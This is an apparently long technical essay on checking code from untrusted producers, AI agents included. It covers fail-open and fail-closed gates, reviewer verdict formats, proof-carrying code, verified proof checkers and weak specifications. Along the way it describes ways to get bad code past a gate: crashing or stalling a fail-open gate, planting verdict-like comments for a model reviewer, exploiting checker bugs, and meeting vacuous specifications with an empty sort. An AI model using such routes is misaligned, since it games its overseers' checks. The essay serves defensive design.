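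The default is `Fail`, but software installed on a cluster can have a different default. *Admission Webhooks*, in the version 2.13 manual for KEDA, lists `Ignore` as the default for KEDA, which scales programs with demand, and tells users to switch to `Fail` if validation must always happen.

Kubernetes also counts requests rejected because a webhook broke separately from requests the webhook refused. A code cascade should do the same. An agent that is told only that its filter "failed" may rewrite correct code because a test machine was down.

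Failing open is sometimes harmless. Some webhooks modify requests, for example by filling in a missing setting. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends letting these fail open and validating the final state in a separate step. If the modifying webhook is down, a request that already complies still goes through, and the validating step can reject one that doesn't. A code cascade could treat an automatic repair tool the same way. If the tool crashes, the unrepaired filter continues to the gates, which have to check the final version anyway.

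Complete mediation is harder to achieve than a default refusal. If an operator limits a webhook to objects with particular labels, users who control the labels can avoid it. A webhook configured to match only one exact API version can also be bypassed by requesting the same change through another version. Neither bypass involves an error, so `failurePolicy` does not apply.

The policies can be missing. Kubernetes (2026) describes a gap between when a cluster starts taking requests and when someone creates its policies, which can be significant when operators restore a cluster from a backup. A user with enough privileges can also delete the policies, because ordinary webhooks can't intercept changes to their own configuration. Version 1.36 added an experimental feature that loads policies from files on disk before the server takes any requests. These policies can also protect the ordinary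 ones from deletion. If a file is invalid at startup, the server refuses to start. If someone later replaces a good file with an invalid one, the server keeps the previous good configuration and logs the error. Anyone who can edit the files can still change the policies, and each server loads its own copy without comparing it with the others.

### When an attacker can cause the failure

Failing open adds little risk when outages are unrelated to the code. Suppose a gate passes 10% of bad filters and is down 0.1% of the time. Failing open raises the share of bad filters that get through to about 10.1%. But if the producer of the code can crash the gate at will, it can get every bad filter through.

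Web browsers have long faced this problem when checking whether a website's certificate, which proves the site's identity, has been revoked. The authority that issued a certificate can revoke it, for instance after someone steals the site's private key. Browsers could check for this by querying the authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer came, they accepted the certificate anyway, which browser developers call soft-fail. Refusing it would be hard-fail. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on ImperialViolet, the blog of Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Status servers sometimes fail, and hotel networks often require a secure connection to their login pages while blocking access to those servers.

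To use a stolen key against a visitor, an attacker must intercept the visitor's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the status query too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check may work 99% of the time, but the other 1% includes the attacks. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) reports that many applications and operating-system libraries still appear to accept the certificate when the query goes unanswered.

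Langley thought soft-fail revocation checks were still worthwhile for signed programs. An attacker who emails a malicious program with a revoked signature doesn't necessarily control the recipient's network, so the revocation query will often get through. The same soft-fail check can therefore be nearly useless in a browser but useful in an installer, depending on whether the attacker can make the query fail.

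Producers of code can usually keep a gate from deciding, because the gate takes their files as input. A hostile producer might write an expression nested so deeply that the analyzer runs out of memory, or a program that never finishes its tests. Slow evaluation can also be enough to prevent a decision. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation*, a vendor's guide to running the policy engine OPA, describes policies so inefficient that the engine can't answer before the webhook's timeout. If larger submissions take longer to evaluate, a producer could get code through a fail-open gate just by making it large. An AI agent could do this without intending an attack, because if a timeout counts as a pass, retrying or training against the gate favors programs too complicated to analyze.

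Failing closed removes that reward, but it lets an attacker who can crash the gate stop every release, including urgent repairs. Langley raised the same objection to hard-fail in browsers, where taking down one status server could have made many websites unreachable. Code gates can limit the damage by running each submission in a separate process with its own time and memory limits, so that a hostile submission blocks only itself.

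The web has since moved toward designs that avoid the live query. Must-Staple, an earlier fail-closed proposal, required a site to supply a recent status statement with its certificate. Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* that it was unpopular because it tied a site's availability to a server the site's owner didn't control. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. Aas (2025) writes in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the main reason was privacy, because each query revealed to the authority which site someone was visiting.

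Firefox now keeps a compressed list of revoked certificates on the user's machine. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the browser updates the list every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day. Because the lookup is local, an attacker can't defeat it by blocking a query at the moment of attack. The attacker has to block the updates from the time of the revocation onward, which ImperialViolet judged much harder when Chrome adopted a smaller list of this kind. However, the list is always somewhat out of date. A code cascade can take the same approach by downloading its lists of known vulnerabilities in advance and treating them as expired evidence after a set maximum age.

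### A reviewer whose reply has no verdict

A compiler reports success or failure in a fixed form, but a program has to find a language-model reviewer's verdict in free text. The reply may be cut off at a length limit, be a refusal, or call the filter safe in one paragraph and point out an overflow in the next. A program that accepts the code unless it finds the word "reject" will accept it in all three cases, except when that word happens to appear. Looking for "approve" is hardly better, because the reply might read "I cannot approve this".

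The format Kubernetes requires for webhook responses is a good model for a reviewer's reply. A valid response repeats a random identifier from the request and sets a field called `allowed` to true or false. The cascade can treat any other reply as no verdict. The identifier matters because the reviewer might quote a comment in the filter's source that looks like a verdict. If the producer submits the file before the cascade generates the identifier, it can't put the right value in that comment. This keeps the program from mistaking a quotation for the reviewer's own answer, though the comment could still persuade the reviewer to approve bad code.

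The gate still needs a rule for unreadable replies. Suppose the reviewer accepts 10% of bad filters, rejects 60% and gives an unreadable reply for 30%, perhaps because it hedges on filters that look bad. It accepts 85% of good filters, rejects 5% and gives an unreadable reply for 10%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a second reply doesn't depend on the first.

| Response to an unreadable reply | Bad filters accepted | Good filters refused |
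|---|---|---|
| Accept | 40% | 5% |
| Refuse | 10% | 15% |
| Ask once more, then refuse | 13% | 6.5% |

Asking once more is a reasonable compromise because it recovers most of the good filters while letting through slightly more bad ones. The program must stop at the first readable verdict, since asking again after a clear rejection would give bad code another chance. If a hostile comment garbles every reply, the second attempt fails too, and the cascade refuses the filter.

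### The price of refusing

When gates fail closed, an outage at any one of them can delay a submission. Suppose a cascade has eight gates, each available 99.9% of the time, with independent outages. All eight are available 0.999^8 of the time, or about 99.2%, so outages block about 0.8% of submissions.

False rejections can block far more good code than outages do. If each of the eight gates wrongly refuses 2% of good code, again independently, about 85% of good code passes (0.98^8) and the cascade refuses the other 15%. Out of 1,000 good submissions a day, outages block about 8 and mistaken verdicts about 149. Switching to fail-open would recover at most the 8, so a team annoyed by constant refusals should usually check the accuracy of its gates first.

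Both totals are probably too high because they assume the gates are independent. If all eight gates rely on the same storage service, many of their outages will coincide, and the blocked share could be nearer 0.1%. Gates may also refuse the same good programs, as when several analyzers cannot handle unusual but safe code, which would bring the total below 15%. The averages also don't show when outages occur. A gate with 99.9% availability is down for almost nine hours a year, and if those hours fall together, a team may be unable to release anything for a whole working day.

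### When stopping is dangerous

Saltzer and Schroeder called refusal the safe outcome, but they also counted keeping authorized people from using a system as a security violation. Refusing a new packet filter is safe only if the machine can do without it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the current filter, refusing the repair because the proof tool is down leaves the flaw open.

Cisco warns that a single failed webhook request can keep a Kubernetes cluster's own components from starting and eventually bring down the whole cluster. A gate can also block its own recovery. In an example from Kubernetes, a webhook requires every new program to have a certain label, but the webhook's own program lacks it. When the machine running the webhook becomes unhealthy, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement elsewhere, and the webhook rejects it. Operators avoid this by exempting the webhook's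 own area of the cluster from its checks, which leaves a small gap in complete mediation.

Releasing an undecided submission is better than refusing it when q × H is less than D, where q is the chance that the submission is bad, H is the harm if it is bad and released, and D is the harm from refusing it. If 5% of undecided repairs are bad and releasing a bad one does ten times as much harm as a delay, the expected harm of releasing is half that of waiting, so failing open makes sense. If an attacker can cause the gate to fail, q may be close to 1, and the same values of H and D favor refusing. An estimate of q from ordinary outages therefore does not apply during an attack.

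The designer can often avoid this choice, most simply by running several copies of the gate, as Kubernetes recommends for webhooks. If two copies are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down about one millionth of the time. Eight such pairs would block 0.0008% of submissions, compared with 0.8% for eight single gates. This requires extra machines, and it doesn't help with a file that crashes the gate, because the same file will crash an identical copy. A backup built from different software might survive, but it has to be just as strict as the main gate, because an attacker who can crash the main gate then only has to get past the backup.

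Another option is to keep running the last approved version. Kubernetes does this with its policy files, and Styra advises operators to return to a known good policy when a new one is too slow. If the gate could not decide on an update to the packet filter, the old filter would stay in place and traffic would keep flowing, but the user would go without the update. If the update fixes a security flaw, an attacker who can prevent the gate from deciding can keep the vulnerable version running. This option is also unavailable for a first installation, which has no earlier version.

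When neither works, a person can override the gate. Kubernetes' reference includes a sample condition named `breakglass`, which lets users with a special permission skip a webhook. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that human judgment can discourage abuse. An override for the packet filter could require a named engineer to give a reason and identify the exact file by its digest. The override should expire after, say, 24 hours, and the system should then remove the filter unless the missing gate has accepted it. The `breakglass` condition checks only the permission, so a team would have to add the reason and the time limit.

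An override gives up the gate's guarantee and relies on a person who is probably in a hurry. Permission to override also becomes worth stealing, and the agent that wrote the code must never have it. Reviewers will give overrides proper attention only if they are rare. If engineers used them for false rejections as well as outages, the eight-gate cascade would produce about 156 requests per 1,000 good submissions, and whoever handled them would probably soon approve them by habit.

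The cascade can also release the code with a label showing which checks it completed. A filter that passed its tests but ran out of time in the proof tool might run on a test machine but not in the production kernel, which requires the proof. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) uses a mild form of this in an assistant for scientific literature. Its search agents mark their results as resolved, not found or thinly supported, and if a later audit can't verify a citation, the system attaches a warning to the answer instead of withholding it.

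Labels leave enforcement to whoever runs the code, who may ignore them. A label that gives only the strongest check completed can also mislead, because checks have no single order of strength. A filter labeled with a proof of memory safety may never have passed a test for port 23. The label should therefore give the strongest completed check for each property, and the kernel's loader should treat a missing entry as a check that never ran.

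## How can a small checker accept code from a producer it does not trust?

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code, in which the producer of code such as a packet filter attaches a formal proof that it is safe. The kernel only has to check the proof, instead of working out for itself whether the code is safe.

Their examples were also packet filters, several of which they wrote by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. A prototype assembler packaged each filter with its proof. Each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no further checks. These filters were faster than ones built with the Berkeley Packet Filter (from which eBPF later grew), software fault isolation (which adds checks to a program's memory accesses), or the safe language Modula-3. In 1997 Necula developed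 the idea into a general framework for running code from untrusted sources.

### From a safety policy to a proof

The process has four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, one rule could be that a filter may read byte i of an n-byte packet only if 0 ≤ i < n.
2. A program called a verification-condition generator goes through the code and writes down a logical statement, the verification condition. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy.
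3. The producer proves the statement and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The host generates the statement again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

Here is a simplified filter that drops packets for port 23. The lower half of an IPv4 packet's first byte gives the header's length in units of four bytes, and the destination port starts two bytes after the header ends.

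```
1  if n < 20: return KEEP
2  b = packet[0]
3  p = 4 × (b mod 16) + 2
4  if p + 2 > n: return KEEP
5  port = 256 × packet[p] + packet[p + 1]
6  if port = 23: return DROP
7  return KEEP
```

Line 5 reads two bytes. The condition for the second one, `packet[p + 1]`, collects what the earlier lines have established and asks whether the read stays inside the packet:

```
For all n, b and p:
if    n ≥ 20
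and   p = 4 × (b mod 16) + 2
and   p + 2 ≤ n
then  0 ≤ p + 1 < n
```

The proof is short. Since b mod 16 is between 0 and 15, p is between 2 and 62, so p + 1 isn't negative. And since p + 2 is at most n, p + 1 is less than n.

The proof needs the upper bound of 62 only because a processor's arithmetic wraps around. If p could be 2^64 − 2, adding 2 in a 64-bit register would give 0, and the check on line 4 would pass even though p + 1 would be far outside the packet.

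The generator can't follow a loop through every possible number of rounds, so the producer supplies an invariant, a statement that is true whenever a new round begins, such as "i is at most n". The generator then adds the conditions that the invariant is true when the loop starts and that each round preserves it.

People rarely write such proofs by hand. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes certifying compilers, which either fail or return compiled code with a proof about it. The user doesn't have to trust the compiler, because the proof is about the compiled code itself. If the property is type safety, type annotations can serve as the proof and a type checker can check them, as in Java.

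### Why checking is easier than proving

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example of the difference that is small enough to follow by hand. It has two variables, x and y, each either true or false, and four requirements:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values satisfy all four requirements. A solver could show this by trying all four combinations of values, but with 300 variables there would be 2^300, or about 10^90. Real solvers use far more efficient methods, though nobody knows one that is fast for every set of requirements.

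The proof has two steps, each with hints that list the earlier lines to use. The first step uses lines 1 and 2 to conclude that x is true, because if x were false, line 1 would force y to be true and line 2 would then fail. This conclusion becomes line 5. The second step uses lines 5, 3 and 4 to derive a contradiction. Since x is true, line 3 forces y to be true, and line 4 then fails. The checker only follows the hints, so it never has to search.

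Each step takes little computation to check, but a proof can have very many steps. The largest proof in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes. Cai and colleagues mention that ExoBPF, an earlier attempt to bring proof-carrying code to eBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large. In a variant called abstraction-carrying code, the certificate is the result of a program analysis. *Certificate size reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code* (2010) looks for ways to make these certificates smaller, since they have to be sent with the code.

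### What happens if someone tampers with the proof?

If an attacker changes line 4 of the filter to `if p > n`, the host generates a new condition from the changed code, with p ≤ n in place of p + 2 ≤ n. This condition is false because a 22-byte packet with a 20-byte header has p = 22, and the filter would read bytes 22 and 23, both outside the packet. A false statement has no valid proof, so a sound checker rejects any proof the attacker attaches.

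An attacker also gains nothing by changing only the proof. Either a step no longer follows and the checker rejects the proof, or the result is another valid proof that the original code obeys the policy. If the attacker changes both the code and the proof and the checker still accepts them, the new code also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee therefore needed neither cryptography nor an outside authority to vouch for the code.

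This protects only what the policy covers. If an attacker changes 23 to 24 on line 6, every memory condition stays the same, so the old proof still works. The filter is still safe for the kernel's memory, but it now blocks the wrong port.

### What the host still has to trust

The argument so far depends on the checker being sound and the host generating the right condition. A fault in any of four parts could let an unsafe filter through.

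| Trusted part | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Proof checker and its rules | The checker skips a step, so a false proof passes |
| Safety policy | The policy covers reads but forgets writes |
| Condition generator | The generator overlooks the read on line 5, so nobody has to prove it safe |
| Model of the machine | The model ignores wraparound, so a proof is valid on paper and wrong on the processor |

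The condition generator is a particular worry because it is a large program that has to account for what every instruction does. In 2001, Andrew Appel proposed a stricter version, foundational proof-carrying code. The host defines what each machine instruction does and what the policy requires, using only ordinary logic and mathematics. The producer then has to prove directly that the program never violates the policy when run on that machine. The producer can still use a condition generator and convenient rules about types or memory, but must also prove them correct, so the host no longer has to trust them.

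The recipient must then trust the definitions of the machine and the policy, plus a checker for the basic rules of logic. That checker can be much smaller than one with special rules for each kind of program, but the producer has to prove considerably more.

### Proofs for the programs Linux refuses

Linux's eBPF verifier analyzes each path through a program itself, so it needs no proof from the producer. But it refuses some safe programs, like the earlier one that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. Cai and colleagues point out that even a harmless rearrangement by the compiler can make the verifier refuse a program it had accepted. A more precise analysis in the kernel would accept more programs, but it would be slower and add complicated code where a bug does the most damage.

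Two projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, ask for a proof only where the verifier gets stuck. The verifier takes the facts it knows about the path, P, and the safety condition it couldn't establish, C, and forms the statement "P is true and C is false". If no values satisfy this statement, the access is safe. For the 800-byte buffer, where u is the length of the first record, the statement is:

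```
0 ≤ u ≤ 800  and  u + (800 − u) > 800
```

In BCF, the kernel pauses its analysis and sends the statement to cvc5, a solver outside the kernel, which searches for a proof that nothing satisfies the statement. Proof-Carrying BPF does this search at compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier and stores the proofs in the program file. In both systems, the kernel checks the proof and still refuses the program if the check fails. According to Cai and colleagues, these projects have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it previously refused. The proof for the buffer is 852 bytes.

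However, BCF moved the risk into its proof checker, where Cai and colleagues found the 13 bugs mentioned earlier. One bug made the checker accept any equation under two of its rules. Ordinary proofs often used these rules, and 7.2% of the proof steps in BCF's own evaluation went unchecked as a result. In the buffer's proof, the step showing that start plus length equals 800 uses one of these rules. That equation is true, but the checker would also have accepted 900.

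Another bug came from a rule that ignored wraparound. The rule simplified y × a < x × a by comparing y with x and checking the sign of a, which is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But with signed 8-bit numbers, if y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. That is less than 0, so the original comparison is true. The simplified version is false, because a is positive and 64 isn't less than 0.

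The rule therefore equates something true with something false, which lets a proof derive anything. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that used it to "prove" whatever the kernel required. They found the bug only when they tried to prove the rule correct and couldn't.

### What Keel proves

Keel, the replacement checker that Cai and colleagues published in November 2026, accepts the same certificates as BCF. They first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and proved that each of its 50 rules yields only conclusions that follow from the statement under test. So if the last step is a contradiction, no values can satisfy the statement.

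The kernel can't run Lean, so the checker also has a C version of about 6,600 lines. Proofs show that this version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does, that it never misuses memory, and that it frees all the memory it takes, even if the kernel refuses some of its requests.

A hostile producer could still try to stall the kernel, for instance by sending a short certificate that takes exponentially long to check. Keel sets a time budget and a memory budget, both proportional to the size of its input. It deducts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget is too low. Cai and colleagues proved that time and memory use therefore grow at most linearly with the size of the input. None of the real certificates exceeded either budget.

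In tests on 1,588 compiled eBPF files from real projects, the kernel loaded 1,226 and refused 362, whether it used Keel or BCF as the checker. In a separate set of 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted all those that BCF accepted and 16 more valid ones. Most checks took 12 to 13 microseconds, and Keel was 1.3 times faster in total, so the proofs about the checker did not slow it down. Writing those proofs took much more work, with 52,398 lines to connect the C code to the Lean version and another 12,863 for the time and memory bounds.

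The AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write those proofs and the C code. Lean checks every proof, so Cai and colleagues don't rely on the tools being right. In effect, they treat the tools as untrusted producers of proof-carrying code.

Keel is foundational in that the kernel no longer has to trust the checker or its rules. But it doesn't go as far as Appel's proposal, because the eBPF verifier still generates the statement to prove. If the verifier describes the path incorrectly, Keel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean's proof checking also has to be correct, but Cai and colleagues leave Lean out of their list of trusted parts.

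### Verified checkers written by AI agents

Philipp's earlier cascade relied on GNATprove's verdicts without checking them. His second study, published in November 2026, examines how far such verdicts can be trusted, using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus translates each program and its specification into queries for a solver called z3, and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. Anyone can test a claimed solution by plugging in the values, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to check. An agent could therefore get incorrect code past Verus by triggering a bug in z3.

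Philipp had agents modify z3 to produce a certificate with each of these answers and write checkers for the certificates. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. Agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed them. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers. One comes from a specification and soundness proof in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. The other is a faster Rust program verified with Verus.

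The Rust checkers rely on Verus, which relies on z3, so this looks circular. Philipp addresses this by running the checkers on z3's answers about the checkers themselves. A query counts as certified only if a checker that came from Isabelle also accepts it, and that checker depends on neither Verus nor z3.

All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. Of these, 3,533 came from verifying the three Rust checkers, and the rest came from Philipp's own 17 example packages. He says the result doesn't estimate coverage for Rust code in general. Certifying the queries took about as long as Verus took to verify the packages.

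The study also found errors in existing tools. The solver z3 reported some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable. One proof checker accepted a final step that had no justification. Another read −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base 8, so it accepted a proof that was wrong for the actual input.

A solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, so it proved a different problem from the one it was given. Philipp's verified checker for the proof's format accepted the proof because it was valid. The fourth step of proof-carrying code guards against this mismatch by requiring the host to derive the statement to be proved from its own reading of the input.

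Philipp lists everything his set-up still trusts, including Isabelle's core, several compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust programs, the code that reads input files and prints verdicts, and the specifications. A human reviewed about 5,100 lines of specifications, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust.

Some of these trusted parts have already failed. The version of Verus that Philipp used has three known bugs that let it verify false claims, although none affects the checkers. An early version of one checker would still pass verification if its "accept" and "reject" exits were swapped, because the proof covered the decision but not the message on the screen. A reviewing agent found that two trusted readers split a specially written symbol differently, which let a false query be certified. When Philipp planted faults, the verified checkers rejected every false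 certificate, and the gaps were in the ordinary tools around them.

### Certificates for GPU programs

The proofs for the packet filter cover only memory safety. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) aim to prove that a program computes the right answer. LARK handles GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Each kernel comes with a simple reference version written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

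Before any GPU program arrives, the team fixes a Lean model of the processor and of each operation, and compares the operations with real hardware. A certificate then requires proofs of three things about the program, and Lean checks them all:

- No two threads interfere with each other's data between synchronization points.
- A version that an agent has divided into manageable segments behaves exactly like the original.
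- The segmented version gives the same result as the reference.

LARK's translator, a program with no AI model in it, writes the first proof, and an agent attempts only the parts that the translator can't prove. Agents write the other two proofs. Fixed definitions produce the theorem from the task description, and no agent writes any of it.

The first proof can catch bugs that tests miss. In one example, a matrix multiplication lacks a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other, so one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The code may still pass every test on a particular GPU if the timing there happens to prevent the error. In LARK, the proof fails, and the failure identifies two threads that access the same memory cell.

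GLM 5.3 certified 10 of 12 basic programs in each of two GPU languages and 9 of 12 in a third. Claude Opus 5.5 certified all five of the more complex programs, and GLM 5.3 certified one of them. Two smaller models certified only 3 of the 12 basic programs. Finding the proofs takes a lot of computation. In one of the languages, GLM 5.3 read an average of about 315 million tokens for each program it certified. Rechecking a finished certificate needs only Lean and its standard mathematics library, not an AI model.

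Zhang and colleagues also made 42 small changes that broke certified programs, and LARK rejected them all. LARK accepted nine of ten programs adapted from widely used software. The tenth has a data race in which one thread reads a value that another may be changing. The race is harmless because the program then discards the value, so this is another case of a sound check rejecting code that works.

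Every certificate comes with a list of substantial assumptions. LARK treats arithmetic as exact, so the proof doesn't cover rounding errors or overflow, and ordinary tests have to check for those. It also treats memory as unlimited, so the proof doesn't rule out writing past the end of the program's allocated memory.

LARK also relies on a published result, not checked in Lean, that threads which don't interfere can be treated as running one after another. An agent wrote the Lean version of each PyTorch reference, with only random tests as evidence that the two match. For the ten programs from existing software, the theorem is about an adapted version, and nine of the adaptations changed what the code does in some way, such as by reading 64-bit numbers as 32-bit ones.

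### Proofs that can hide their data

The host reads the entire proof to check any of these certificates. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) instead proposes succinct cryptographic proofs, which are short and quick to check even when the computation behind them is long. These proofs can also be zero-knowledge, meaning the checker can verify them without seeing the private data involved.

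The method starts by turning logic into arithmetic, with zero for true and positive numbers for false. The claim "port = 23" becomes (port − 23)², which is zero only if the port is 23. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. If d is 0 when the filter drops a packet and 1 when it keeps it, then "the port was 23 and the filter dropped the packet" becomes:

```
(port − 23)² + d²
```

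A longer computation becomes a table in which each column points to an earlier result that justifies it. In Gabbay's example, the column for 2² = 4 points to 2¹ = 2, which points to 2⁰ = 1. A table containing only 2² = 4 fails, even though the equation is true, because no other column supports it.

The producer then has to show that the resulting polynomials have the right values without sending the table. A standard technique is to compare polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker picks from 2^128 possible points, a false claim passes with probability about 3 in 10^33.

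A false statement can have a cryptographic proof that the checker accepts, even though it has no valid formal proof. Security depends on such a proof being practically impossible to find, so relying on the checker also means trusting the cryptographic assumptions and the translation into polynomials.

Hiding the packet filter itself helps little, since the kernel needs the bytecode to run it. Hiding the evidence could help if it is confidential. For example, a company could show that its filter passes a secret set of tests without letting future producers train against them. Gabbay's paper is a proposal and leaves auditing and deployment to a full implementation.

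## What if the specification is wrong or says almost nothing?

A proof checker can confirm that code meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. Suppose an AI agent has to write a sorting routine, and the specification requires only that the output be in order:

```
for all positions i < j in the output:  output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

The agent submits this program:

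```
sort(input):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two positions to compare, so it can't be out of order. The program therefore meets the specification for every input, and a sound checker correctly accepts the short proof of this, even though the specification is weak.

The standard specification for sorting, given for example in *Loop invariants* (2012), has a second condition:

```
for every value v:  v occurs as many times in the output as in the input
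```

The value 3 occurs twice in the input [3, 1, 3] but never in the empty list. The program now violates its specification, so no valid proof exists and a sound checker will reject any proof the agent attaches. The condition has to count how often each value occurs. If it only required the same values to appear in both lists, a program could drop the duplicate and return [1, 3]. The new condition also catches honest mistakes, such as a routine that overwrites one item while moving another. But the producer must now also prove that the algorithm never loses or adds an item.

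Likewise, a packet filter that drops everything meets a specification that only forbids keeping packets for port 23.

### Omissions, trivial conditions and unproved assumptions

The first sorting specification omits something the user wanted, but it still rules out some outputs, such as [2, 1]. A trivially true specification rules out nothing, either because every possible output satisfies its postcondition (the condition on the output) or because no input can satisfy its precondition (the condition an input must meet for the guarantee to apply). Even when the specification is right, a proof can fail to show that the code meets it if the proof relies on an assumption that nobody has proved, as some early proofs by Philipp's agent did.

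| Fault | Example for sorting | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The output must be in order but may lose items | Test the specification on wrong outputs, and have a person decide what the user wants |
| Trivially true | The output must have at least zero items | Search the text for a missing postcondition, and use a prover or tests to find one that is always true |
| Unproved assumption | The proof assumes that a loop never loses an item | Inspect the proof and everything it depends on, and have a person review any assumption the gate allows |

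A text search can't reliably recognize a condition that is always true, because the condition may be long or hidden behind a name such as `is_valid`. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Verus, a verifier for Rust, to try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. If either proof succeeds, the specification is trivial.

Among 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, all with AI-written specifications, only 104 specifications (1.5%) were trivial. But 1,672 (about 24%) failed at least one test case, for example by allowing a wrong output or excluding a valid input. A check for trivial specifications would have missed most of the specifications that failed.

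Someone still has to decide which outputs are wrong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may want [1, 2, 3, 4] and another may want [1, 3, 4], with both copies of 2 gone. Either reading can be written as a precise specification that a program provably meets. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that no automatic check can establish which reading is right, because only the user knows the intended meaning.

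People also overlook gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the items that two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but it only required every item in the result to appear in both lists, without repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. An automatic method found the gap by altering correct outputs. Showing people examples instead of formulas may help. A system called TiCoder asks users to approve or reject input-output pairs, chosen where candidate programs disagree. In a small study, professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

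### How much of the "verified" code had a meaningful proof?

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three levels that a single figure for "verified" code can hide:

- The verifier accepts the program.
- The proof refers to the specification, meaning that at least one postcondition mentions something defined in a separate specification file.
- The specification has the intended meaning.

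To measure the first two levels, they rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler translates it into Python. The model made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
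| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier still checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether it computed the right answer. The example in the system's prompt may explain much of this, because it has no postcondition and puts the expected outputs in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report such results rather than the system.

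On HumanEval, 92.6% of attempts passed the ordinary tests, so a proof against a specification that says almost nothing isn't a sign that the code is wrong. But it adds almost nothing to the evidence from the tests.

For the third level, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which writes Dafny and translates it into Rust. VCG rejects any component whose proof doesn't refer to the specification, so all of its verified programs reach the second level. The researchers then ran these programs on hidden tests.

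| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Verified, with proofs that refer to the specification | 1,080 (51.9%) | 1,545 (22.5%) |
| Also passed the hidden tests | 956 (46.0%) | 1,316 (19.2%) |
| Also passed checks of the specification | not reported | 535 (7.8%) |

The hidden tests rejected 11.5% of the verified programs on MBPP-Rust and 14.8% on VeriContest. Some of these failures may be due to a translation error, a time limit or a mistake in the tests rather than a bad specification. The last row gives more direct evidence, obtained by comparing each program's preconditions with the benchmark's and running its postconditions on test cases. Of the 1,316 programs that were verified and worked, only 41% had a specification that passed.

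The second level depends on a syntactic test that takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. The test checks for at least one postcondition that names a condition defined in the specification file. It doesn't check what the condition means. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list, a condition called `MaxCorrect` could require only that the result be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] would pass both the verifier and this test.

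The test also rejects some good specifications. If a programmer wrote both sorting conditions directly in the sorting routine, they would fail because they don't refer to the separate file. Vempaty and colleagues emphasize that the verifier accepted 36 to 52 times as many programs as passed this test, but the share with no postcondition is better evidence of hollow proofs because it doesn't depend on where the programmer put the conditions. All of their own results come from one model, so other models might write postconditions more or less often.

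### Three systems for catching bad specifications

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a specification and has it write a Dafny program with a proof. Its checks mainly stop the agent from changing the task. One confirms that every original precondition and postcondition is still there, and another rejects instructions that make Dafny skip a proof. After Dafny verifies the program, a language model looks for subtler changes, such as a new definition that makes a condition always true. A designer who copies the first check should require the preconditions to match exactly, since an extra precondition can reduce the inputs the guarantee covers.

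These checks aren't designed to catch the weak sorting specification, because AxDafny treats any specification it receives as correct. The agent could leave the sorting specification unchanged and still satisfy it by returning an empty list. Breen and colleagues therefore reviewed the 250 specifications in their benchmark beforehand and corrected 14.

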